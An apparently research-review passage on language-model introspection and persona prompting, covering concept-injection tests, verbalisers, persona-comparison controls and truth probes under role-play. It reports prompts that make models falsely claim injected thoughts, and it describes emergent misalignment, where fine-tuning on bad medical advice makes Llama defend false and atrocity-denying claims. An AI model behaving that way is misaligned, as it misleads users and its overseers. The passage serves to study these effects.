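They also retrained the probe that defines the labels, after randomly shuffling which sentences counted as wrong. The new labels still corresponded to a direction in the hidden states, but no longer to anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This removes the main reason to think that the original success required access to hidden states, even if introspection need not reach every direction. People can report being angry, for example, but not the firing rate of an arbitrary group of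 neurons.

The classifiers also did well in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The researchers gave models false information, such as that George Auriol worked in London (he worked in Paris), and measured how strongly the hidden states encoded each answer. The models then had to predict whether this strength was low, medium or high. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the lookup-table vectors for two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London". Guessing would score 0.33 in the results table.

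| Model and answer | Model's own report | Input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, true answer | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-70B, false answer | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B, true answer | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The comparison was not quite fair, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. The result shows that the names contain enough information to explain the models' scores, perhaps because a name indicates how often the entity appears in training data, but it does not prove that the models relied on the names alone.

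### A prompt that mimics an injection

A classifier that sees only the input text can't explain Lindsey's results, since the text is the same with and without an injection. But in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my hidden states" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a "gaslight" condition. Without injecting anything, they began the prompt with a long series of lines such as "You are obsessed with {}", with a concept filled in.

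When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it never reported an injection on ordinary trials, but it reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of gaslight trials. Gemma's reports of an injected thought were therefore more likely to come from the prompt than from an injection.

Gemma may have given some of these reports just to follow the gaslight prompt, which told it to mention the concept in every response. The instructions asked for a concept only if the model reported an injection. This objection applies less to Singh and colleagues' next test, which added a third answer, prompt manipulation, with which the model could also name the concept. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-70B with one of the two wordings they tried.

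| What happened | Reported nothing | Reported injection | Reported prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably tell an injection from a prompt, and that its reports could reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The first point is clearly right, since the model attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them. Its reports of injection were still somewhat informative. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, these reports would be right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, while reports of prompt manipulation would be right only 32% of the time. But with the other wording, Llama was close to chance overall and tended to report an injection whatever had happened. Singh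 and colleagues also chose the layer and strength at which each model was most accurate, so 58% is probably optimistic.

Defenders can also point to the depth of the injections. Injections into Llama worked best at layer 2 of 80, where changing the hidden states is much like changing the words. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through Claude, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected concepts into Gemma at layer 37 of 62. Models might distinguish prompts from injections better at such depths, although Singh and colleagues tried deeper layers and found them less successful. They could not repeat the test on Claude because it is a closed model. The circuit in Gemma also helps explain how a model produces such reports, but it responds to injections in many different directions, as a general anomaly detector would.

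Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason to be cautious about successful detection. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open-weight model, which sentence they had altered. With an injection at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time and a linear probe on its hidden states 99.1%. Early in training, the probe already reached 98.3% while the model was still guessing. Even with untrained, random weights, the probe reached 37%, compared with 11% for chance. The injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. With an injection of the same relative strength at layer 6, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

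### Putting activations into words

Researchers with access to a language model's hidden states can have a second model, called a verbaliser, describe them in ordinary language. The verbaliser receives the first model's activations in place of some of its own and answers questions about them. Its answers can look like a readout of the first model's thoughts. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether the verbaliser needed the activations to give such answers.

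Their questions concerned simple facts, such as the currency of a country that the first model had read about. They compared two verbalisers, LIT, which requires special training, and Patchscopes, which does not, with the same kind of model given only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text alone. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. LIT was more accurate than the text alone on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 with Llama), so the activations may sometimes help.

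Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT when they used the activations of every token in a layer. A verbaliser could therefore recover "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. In a task they designed to separate the two models' knowledge, the descriptions often reflected what the verbaliser knew. An investigator who used a verbaliser to study "risk" in an open-weight model could describe the verbaliser's concept of risk instead of the model's.

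### A baseline for closed models

Outsiders can't perform injections on a closed model, so they can run only the gaslight half of the experiment. This shows how often the model reports an injection that never happened, but not how often it would detect a real one. The fine-tuning experiments are also becoming harder to repeat because OpenAI is withdrawing the service they used for GPT-4o.

What outsiders can still do is give a second model the same input, including the persona prompt, and ask it to predict the first model's report. If it succeeds, the report needed no privileged access. If it fails, the report may contain information about the first model's states, or it may be noise, so the investigator has to check it against behaviour. The useful quantity is

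surplus = (accuracy of the model's own report) − (accuracy of the second model's prediction)

where accuracy means agreement with what the first model actually does in a separate conversation. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the surplus was 16.7 percentage points when Llama predicted properties of its short answers, and −2 points when it predicted whether it would give way to "Are you sure?"

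The question "Has your understanding of risk changed?" can't be scored this way, because no behaviour would show the answer to be wrong. The investigators in the physician study could instead show the model a cue and a list of words and ask whether it would pick a clinical word as one of the two closest in meaning to the cue. They would then run the forced choice in a new conversation. Suppose that, over 200 lists, the physician predicts its own choices correctly 160 times and a second model predicts them correctly 144 times, a difference of 8 percentage points. This difference depends only on the lists where exactly one of them was right. If the physician alone was right on 30 lists and the second model alone on 14, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

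The second model should be as capable and as similar to the first as possible, since a poor predictor inflates the surplus. It can't be the same model, because the baseline would then have the same privileged access. It should also see examples of the first model's earlier choices. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a self-report has to outperform any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. By that standard, investigators should try several predictors and subtract the best score.

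When asked to predict its choice, a model that always reasons before it answers, like GPT-6 Astra, could make the choice in its hidden reasoning and then copy the answer. It would predict accurately without meeting Lindsey's requirement that the route be internal, and outsiders who can't read the reasoning can't rule this out.

A surplus on questions like these is also of little use in itself, because the investigators could have looked at the choices directly. Self-reports would be most useful where no such check exists, as with a question about the model's representation of "risk". But investigators who relied on them there would be assuming that accuracy carries over from the questions they can check. Binder and colleagues found little sign that it does. Training models to predict their own short answers did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

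### Whose states the report describes

A persona makes self-reports more ambiguous, because "you" can refer to the model or to the character. Plunkett and colleagues' models, answering as Macbeth, reported how much weight Macbeth gives each factor in a choice. Those reports were fairly accurate, but they describe only how the models choose on Macbeth's behalf.

Models can distinguish their own policies from those of a character they simulate. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to steer users towards saying one secret word by default and a different one when simulating a character called Quanta-Lingua. The fine-tuned models usually gave the right word for each. When asked whether they or Quanta-Lingua were more likely to steer a conversation towards a given word, they assigned an average probability of 0.82 to the correct answer. One set of weights can therefore support accurate reports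 about two characters, so an accurate report from the physician does not mean that the persona has replaced what the default assistant represents. Truth probes in open-weight models test more directly whether a model's representation of what is true persists during role-play.

Role-play may also make reports less reliable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected injected concepts best as the ordinary assistant, and it still detected them without false alarms when the roles were reversed or missing. But when the prompt presented the exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, Gemma reported injections that had not happened. The gaslight prompt, which is much like a persona prompt because it tells the model what kind of speaker to be, led the same model to report injected thoughts on almost half of the trials. A physician persona could likewise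 lead a closed model to report that its concept of risk has changed, whether or not it has.

To test whether a persona's self-report reflects more than the model's knowledge of the character, investigators can ask the default assistant, "If you had been told to be an experienced physician, how would you describe risk?" If its answer matches the physician persona's, the model could have produced the report from its general knowledge of physicians, without the persona being active. If the answers differ, the investigators should check which better predicts the persona's choices on tasks that don't mention medicine.

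## Designing a persona comparison

The physician study compared one "helpful assistant" prompt with one "experienced physician" prompt, without repeating any queries. The difference could therefore have come from the persona, the wording of the prompt or chance. A better version would repeat the queries and use several more prompts. It would also set the analysis before the first query, because investigators with many prompts to choose from could easily find one that gives the result they expect.

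### Stating the claim

Removing clinical words from the lists tests whether wording explains the difference between personas, but any difference that remains fits role-play and a change in the model's concept representations equally well. The study's claim should therefore be about the model's choices, such as "the physician persona changes which words the model groups with 'risk'".

The investigators also need to choose a specific outcome. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers on a five-point scale. A general expert prompt, such as "You are an expert economist", hardly changed the average score (4.37, compared with 4.39 for no role). But depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, and accuracy stayed at 4.05.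 With a role selected to fit the question, depth rose further, to 3.92, and clarity fell further, to 4.55.

Xiao and colleagues link the gain in depth more to style than to better facts, which fits the wording interpretation. The answers with selected roles were also longer, and a judge model may prefer long, technical answers. Forced choice avoids this problem because every answer is two words.

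### Checking that the persona took hold

If the physician and the assistant choose the same words, the persona may not affect these choices, or the model may not have adopted it. Asking the model about itself is a weak check, because personas change such answers more easily than they change behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), personas meant to increase agreeableness or self-regulation shifted questionnaire answers as intended, but the models' behaviour in other tasks mostly did not reveal whether they had received the persona.

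Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when questionnaires predict behaviour, using 11 models and four tasks. Questions about a specific intention, such as flipping cards carefully in a card game, predicted behaviour fairly well if the task followed in the same conversation. The average correlation was 0.40, excluding a test of implicit bias where they expected the opposite relationship. A standard personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Personas made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

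Questionnaires have also done poorly in comparisons between models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often. The answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that questionnaires predicted choices poorly, even in scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements.

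The check should therefore use behaviour. The investigators could describe a patient who has just fainted and ask what the model would do first, choosing cases where physicians and laypeople usually differ. These questions should avoid the words in the main task, or the check and the result would measure the same thing. The investigators should also ask them in separate conversations, because a check placed before the word task could create the effect they are looking for. In Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy task, filling in the questionnaire seems to have changed what the models did next.

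### Choosing controls

Even a persona that passes this check may change more than the investigators intended. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models to simulate a user who liked or disliked risk, then asked which of two phone cases the user would choose, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. With two options, their measure of the shift is

S = |P(tangerine | likes risk) − P(tangerine | dislikes risk)|

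All 13 models the researchers tested, including eight they accessed only through an interface, shifted some unrelated choices when the prompt included nothing about the user's tastes. For five open-weight models, the researchers then added to the prompt that the user had no preference in the unrelated matter. S still exceeded 0.15 in 38% to 76% of test cases, depending on the model. When the prompt included a definite preference instead, S exceeded 0.15 in at most 3.6% of cases. The models could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, yet the attitude to risk still affected the choice of colour.

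"Experienced physician" may likewise suggest someone older, richer or more cautious than the default assistant. The table lists conditions the investigators could add and the explanation each one tests.

| Added condition | Example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "You are a doctor with many years of practice" | The exact wording caused the change |
| Neutral text of equal length | A passage about ocean currents | Any text of that length would have the same effect |
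| Irrelevant attribute | "Your favourite colour is green" | Any personal detail would have the same effect |
| Another profession | "You are an experienced lawyer" | Any expert role would have the same effect |
| Named character | "You are Dr. Laura Bennett" | The word "physician" makes clinical words more likely |
| First person | "I am an experienced physician" | The model is adapting to a medical audience |
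| Another answer format | Odd one out of three words | The persona affects how the model handles long lists |

Both the persona prompt and the control prompt need paraphrases. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) used 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas, on the assumption that differences among them reflect sensitivity to wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tried three versions of "You are a native speaker" in 12 languages. The main effects kept their direction across versions, but their size and statistical significance varied. One wording may therefore be enough to find the direction of an effect, but not its size.

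Unrelated text usually has a small effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an investor persona at the start of a simulation, then at every step added the persona again, legal boilerplate of the same length, or nothing. The measured probability of the intended persona was 87.3% with the repeated persona, 62.7% with the boilerplate, and 66.5% with nothing added. On another measure of adherence to the persona, the boilerplate had a small, barely statistically significant effect (p = 0.041).

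The effect can be larger when the persona is a long biography. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), neutral facts of matching length reproduced more than a third of an effect measured inside Llama 3.3 70B. *The Quine Test* (2026) uses models' descriptions of themselves as system prompts and compares them with unrelated prose at three lengths and in two styles, so that the mood of a single passage can't determine the result.

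The most extensive evidence on irrelevant attributes comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. One or other of these attributes had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model.

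Some of this drop is probably chance, because the measure takes the worst result among 12 names or six colours. With 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, at least one would show a false drop in about a quarter of tasks. But the drop was also significant in a regression that did not select the worst case. Larger models were no more robust, although the largest had only 72 billion parameters and closed models may differ.

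In the same study, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, but the relevance of their expertise had little effect. Moving from an unrelated expert to a related one, or from a related one to an expert in the exact field, raised accuracy by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. A physician prompt that changes the model's word choices may therefore not have given it any more medical knowledge.

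Giving a model a named character can produce quite different answers from giving it an explicit description. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models to describe themselves as members of various demographic groups. When told directly that it was, for example, "a Hispanic woman", Gemma-3-27B wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, but none when the prompt gave only a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Across the models, names and an interview format reduced stereotyped vocabulary, whereas small rewordings had no significant effect on the differences between groups. However, names have their own associations. For example, some models associated surnames common among Black Americans with people living in France.

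Explicit persona descriptions may encourage caricature, which *CoMPosT* (2023) defines as exaggerating the characteristics that make a persona identifiable. A model playing a physician might pick "complication" whenever it appears in a list, which few real physicians would do. Investigators could check this by giving physicians some of the same lists. An exaggerated result would still be a real effect of the prompt, but a poor guide to how physicians think about risk.

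The difference between "You are" and "I am" prompts matters because a model may adapt its answers to the user without taking on a role. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave three closed models German survey questions about environmental attitudes. They assigned six professional roles, such as chief financial officer, either to the model ("You are") or to the user ("I am"). Two scales from 0 to 10 measure emotional concern and beliefs, and the table shows how far a role moved a model from its default position on average.

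| Model | "You are a CFO" | "I am a CFO" | Distance between the two average positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Grok shifted most when the role was its own, but Claude shifted most when the role was the user's, so any effect of a physician role on Claude could be largely an adjustment to a medical audience. GPT-5.2's own roles moved it about 70% further than the user's did, although the last column suggests that the wording made little difference, which is how Kunkel and colleagues interpret it. The average positions can coincide because some roles, such as an employee of an environmental group, raise the scores and others lower them, so investigators should compare the two wordings role by role.

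The answer format can reverse a comparison. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested two small models on science questions. With no solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B, but with two examples it scored 16.6 points lower. Averaging the two formats would hide the reversal, so the investigators should report forced choice and odd-one-out results separately. The order of the options can also affect answers, and Kunkel and colleagues excluded three models for this reason. Shuffling the order on every trial would let investigators keep such models and treat the effect as noise.

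### Querying through the provider's interface

The provider of a closed model controls part of the experiment. Chat applications usually add hidden instructions to each conversation, and developer interfaces may do so too. If both personas receive the same hidden instructions, these can't produce a difference on their own, but they can change the size of one. For example, an instruction never to claim medical qualifications would weaken the physician persona. A condition with no system prompt may also not be a neutral baseline, because the hidden instructions remain. The results therefore apply to the service as the provider ran it at the time, and the same weights may behave differently without those instructions.

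Kunkel and colleagues note that changes to models over time limit how well others can reproduce their results. An update in the middle of a study is worse because it can look like an effect of the persona, as when the assistant answers on Monday, the model is updated on Wednesday, and the physician answers on Friday. Investigators can prevent this by mixing the two conditions in random order. They should also use a dated version of the model where one exists, and repeat a fixed set of questions every day to detect changes.

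Refusals can distort the table of choices because they rarely occur at random. Suppose the assistant refuses 1% of the lists and the physician refuses 8%, mostly those containing words like "overdose". The physician's table would lack the data most relevant to medicine. Retrying until the model answers doesn't solve this, because the eventual answers may be unusual. The investigators should report the refusal rate for each persona and repeat the analysis without any list that either persona refused. Lutz and colleagues excluded replies in which the model stopped playing its role, but in a persona comparison the frequency of such replies is itself a result.

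Hidden reasoning makes role-play harder to detect. Before choosing, a model might write "a physician would say complication", which would be good evidence of role-play, but outsiders can't see it. GPT-6 Sol can also answer without reasoning, so the investigators could run the comparison in both modes. If the persona effect appeared only with reasoning, it would probably depend on something the model worked out in its hidden reasoning. An effect in both modes would be harder to interpret, because the model can play a role without writing about it first.

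### Measuring noise

Two runs of the same prompt never give exactly the same table of similarities, so the investigators need to know how much the table varies when the persona stays the same. Suppose they run the forced-choice task with 200 words in six rounds. Each round uses newly shuffled lists, which are the same for both personas, and a new paraphrase of each persona prompt. At 2,600 queries per persona per round, this takes 6 × 2 × 2,600 = 31,200 queries, and each control condition adds 15,600.

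The reliability of a persona's table is the average correlation between its tables from different rounds, so it depends on what varies between rounds. If the investigators changed only the lists, a quirk of the wording would recur in every round and look like part of the persona. Li and Ni suggest treating a setting as noise to average over if the reported result doesn't specify it and any of its values could stand in for another. A claim about "the physician persona" doesn't specify a wording or list order, so both should vary. The claim does name the persona and should also state the answer format.

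Noise lowers the correlation between the assistant's table and the physician's, even if the persona has no effect. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The denominator is the noise ceiling for two noisy tables, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it the same way. If only one table is noisy, the formula includes only that table's reliability. For example, *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares an image model with averaged brain responses. Correcting for the brain data's reliability of 0.732 raised the correlation from 0.390 to 0.456.

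Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two tables are independent, but they won't be if both tables come from the same lists. If "danger", "harm" and "hazard" happen to appear in the same list for "risk", at most two of them can be chosen under either persona, and this shared error makes the tables look more alike. The investigators should therefore correlate the assistant's table from one round with the physician's from another, and average the correlations over all such pairs of rounds.

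### Comparing the two geometries

The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant's table has a reliability of 0.82 and the physician's 0.78, so the denominator is √(0.82 × 0.78) = 0.80. If the correlation between the two personas is 0.80, the corrected value is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.00, and there is no detectable change. If the correlation is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and the model's behaviour has changed by more than the noise can explain.

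The reliabilities must refer to the same kind of table as the observed correlation. Suppose that the 0.80 came from averaging three rounds for the assistant and the other three for the physician. Averages are less noisy, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K rounds as

K × reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × reliability)

With K = 3, the reliabilities rise to 0.93 and 0.91, and the corrected correlation is 0.87. Using the single-round reliabilities would have given 1.00 and hidden a real change.

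The correction is also unstable when reliabilities are low. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier, and got impossible correlations (above 1 in absolute value) in 70 of 100 categories. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals to avoid exaggerating the correlation. In a persona comparison, however, the danger is exaggerating a change. The upper ends give a smaller corrected correlation, which makes the change look bigger, so the lower ends are the cautious choice. If these were 0.77 and 0.72, the observed correlation of 0.60 would become 0.81, which is still well below 1.

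To test for significance, the investigators can swap the persona labels on the two tables within each round, since the labels would be interchangeable if the persona had no effect. They calculate how much better tables agree within a persona than between personas, and repeat this for every possible relabelling. Six rounds allow 2⁶ = 64 relabellings, which form 32 pairs with identical results because swapping every label leaves the groups unchanged. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03. With five rounds, it would be 1/16, or about 0.06.

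The next table compares each prompt with the assistant in the scenario where the physician's observed correlation is 0.60.

| Prompt | Reliability | Correlation with assistant | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour green | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Ocean currents | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| "I am an experienced physician" | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| "You are an experienced lawyer" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
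| "You are an experienced physician" | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Extra text and an irrelevant detail hardly change the choices here. A medical audience and a different profession each change them somewhat, but less than the physician persona does. If removing all clinical words from the vocabulary raised the physician's figure from 0.75 to 0.83, vocabulary would account for only part of the change.

Only 199 of the 19,900 word pairs include "risk", so the word could move a long way between personas and the corrected correlation for the whole vocabulary could still be 1.00. The investigators should therefore also compare the row for "risk" separately. With 26 choices per round, a single row may be too noisy for Spearman's correction, but pooling the six rounds gives 156 choices for each persona.

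### Why a change in choices is not enough

Suppose that the physician's figure is 0.75 and that the effect survives every control. The persona has then changed the model's choices, but there are still two ways this could have happened. Let s_ij be the similarity between cue i and candidate j in the model's hidden states, and let m_j be how medical the candidate is. The model picks the two candidates with the highest scores, where

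score_ij = s_ij + λm_j

On the role-play reading, the similarities s_ij stay the same and the persona raises λ from zero, because a physician would favour medical words. On the representation reading, λ stays at zero and each similarity changes by the amount that λm_j added under role-play. Both readings give the same scores and therefore the same choices, so no number of forced-choice queries can distinguish them.

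An effect on tasks unrelated to medicine might still come from a more complete performance of the character, even though the character's job gives it no reason to answer differently on those tasks. A model can extend a character well beyond its description. In Ren and colleagues' study, for example, simulated users chose tangerine phone cases although they had no stated reason to.

The investigators could also ask the default assistant to predict the physician's choices, as with self-reports. If the predictions matched the choices, role-play would be enough to explain them, but the similarities might still have changed. If they did not match, the model might be worse at describing a physician than at playing one. To find out whether s or λ changed, the investigators would have to measure the similarities in the hidden states under the persona prompt.

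## What persona prompts change inside open-weight models

Investigators can read an open-weight model's hidden states while a persona prompt is in place. The most detailed evidence concerns how models represent truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing Charles Darwin also represents Darwin's mistakes as true.

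### Playing Darwin

The experiment used 15 characters, of whom ten were historical people such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false by today's standards, so if a persona affects them differently, the character's views probably explain part of the difference.

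To measure what the model represents as true, the researchers trained a probe on the hidden states of 800 true and 800 false statements, without any persona. The probe's score for a new statement is the estimated log odds that it is true. To compare models, they rescaled the scores:

z = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement has a z of 0 and a typical true one has a z of 1. The lift is the increase in z after an intervention. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's replies raised the z of false statements that the character believed from about 0.38 to 0.43, a lift of 0.05. True statements that the character also believed had a z of 0.86.

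Two further tests measured behaviour. In the first, the researchers put a claim into the model's previous reply and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. Another language model judged whether the reply defended the claim in the first test, and whether it reasoned as if the claim were true in the second.

Given only a system prompt, Llama answered in character every time it was asked about details such as its name, birthplace and occupation, for all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting nevertheless barely changes the truth representation. They plot the lift and the share of claims defended under prompting but don't give the numbers. However, they say the share defended rises from the shallowest method to the deepest, which puts prompting below the 14.2% they found for persona fine-tuning.

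### Three kinds of training

The table compares three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in character. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and views. A second model wrote replies that fitted this description, and Llama was trained to favour those replies over its own, then trained on descriptions of itself as the character. The last row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in many areas.

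| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters believed but only 0.5% of the false statements their characters would have rejected, so a tendency to give in cannot fully explain the low rate for persona fine-tuning. They also often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. The role-play reading predicts this, since a model can keep up Darwin's manner without treating his errors as worth defending.

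Character training and emergent misalignment look alike in behaviour but differ in lift. This contrast is less certain than it looks in the table, because the three lifts weren't all measured the same way. The +0.124 is the difference between how far the believed and the rejected statements moved at layer 30 of 80, while the other two figures are direct lifts. When those two are also measured as differences, at layer 56, character training scores +0.201 and persona fine-tuning −0.029, so their order stays the same.

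The +0.28 comes from the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The 56% covers all 13 categories of false statement tested, for which the average lift is only about +0.11. The misaligned models also often defended false statements about neutral facts, although in Llama the probe scores for these hardly changed. Whether these models defend a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe scores it as true.

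The choice of probe also affects the results. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model. For character training at layer 56, the figure is +0.201 with the retrained probe, +0.04 with the original probe, and +0.39 with the original direction and a new calibration. But emergent misalignment produces a large lift with either the original or a retrained probe.

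Another control shows that the amount of training does not explain the gap between misalignment and ordinary persona fine-tuning. The researchers trained one Llama model on 7,049 replies in the character of Ada Lovelace and another on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model had a lift of +0.17 and defended 3.3% of its claims, compared with +0.44 and 45.8% for the misaligned model.

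### The protection gap

One result seems to contradict the claim that prompting changes little. Sturgeon and colleagues calculated how far a system prompt moved the probe score of each kind of false statement, and subtracted one change from the other:

protection gap = Δ(believed by the character) − Δ(rejected by the character)

In Llama the gap was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. The gap can be positive even when the believed statements move away from "true", as they did at layer 30. There, the persona prompt lowered the scores of the believed statements (the character's own errors) by 0.91, those of the rejected statements by 1.88, and those of simple facts that were true in every period by 2.38.

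The +0.86 is also in raw log odds rather than on the scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen 3 8B, the rescaled gap under prompting was only +0.033 and was positive for just nine of the 15 characters. The paper gives no rescaled gap for Llama under prompting, but the raw figure can be roughly converted using the character training results. Llama's gap at layer 56 after character training was +0.56 in raw log odds and +0.04 when rescaled with the original probe. At that rate, +0.86 would be about +0.06, or 6% of the distance from false to true.

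Some of the Llama results call for more caution than the paper shows. The researchers trained the probe on plain text and applied it to text in chat format. At layer 56 it distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but between layers 24 and 30 it did no better than chance. The changes for separate categories and the +0.124 for character training both come from layer 30, so the figures from layer 56 deserve more weight.

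The gap may also have little to do with truth. After a prompt that sets the scene in Victorian England, a sentence about the ether is less surprising than a falsehood that no Victorian believed. A probe that partly tracks how plausible a sentence is in its context would produce the same gap. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe might do this, and they trained a second probe to separate the believed statements from the rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was unrelated to that of the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003. This shows that the truth probe is not simply detecting period beliefs. But they didn't train the second probe to detect plausibility in context, so the truth probe may still partly track it.

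Their controls give mixed evidence about how much the particular character matters. In one version, they replaced the system prompt with 32 biographical questions and answers. In Llama, facts about the right character gave a gap of +0.88 and a mixture of facts about the other 14 characters gave +0.67 (both at layer 30), so most of the effect didn't require facts about Darwin. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

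If plausibility inflates the gap, the change in the truth representation under prompting is even smaller than it looks, which supports the main conclusion. A more serious worry is that the probe was applied to the wrong part of the model.

### Where to read the hidden states

Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message and read the hidden state at the statement's last token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, found signs that a persona is active mainly while the model writes its own replies. They used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, and tracked a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. Holding the hidden states near the assistant's end of this direction during the model's replies changed the readings on those replies but hardly affected the readings on the user's messages.

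In a second experiment, they altered only the stored information from the model's earlier replies, which the model uses when it generates later tokens. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. So the model seems to get its current persona partly from its previous replies. If so, a truth probe applied to a user's message could miss a change that would appear in the model's answer.

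Beckmann and Butlin call these results, which come from one model, preliminary. *Many Are My Names* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features bring back the ordinary assistant in the middle of a role-play. In conversations with several turns, steering with them worked only if it covered at least part of a later user message. The model's processing of the user's message therefore seems to affect which persona answers.

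Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results don't change significantly when they put the statement in the model's own turn. The appendix they cite for this describes only checks with retrained probes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. Their behavioural tests, which don't depend on where the probe reads, also suggest that the characters' false beliefs are shallow.

### When the truth reading flips

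The strongest evidence against a stable truth representation comes from a study that did read the model's own turn. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions together with each possible answer, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". For each set of questions they computed

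margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

where the score comes from a probe for factual answers. Suppose that, for "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means that the probe reads the wrong answers as the factual ones.

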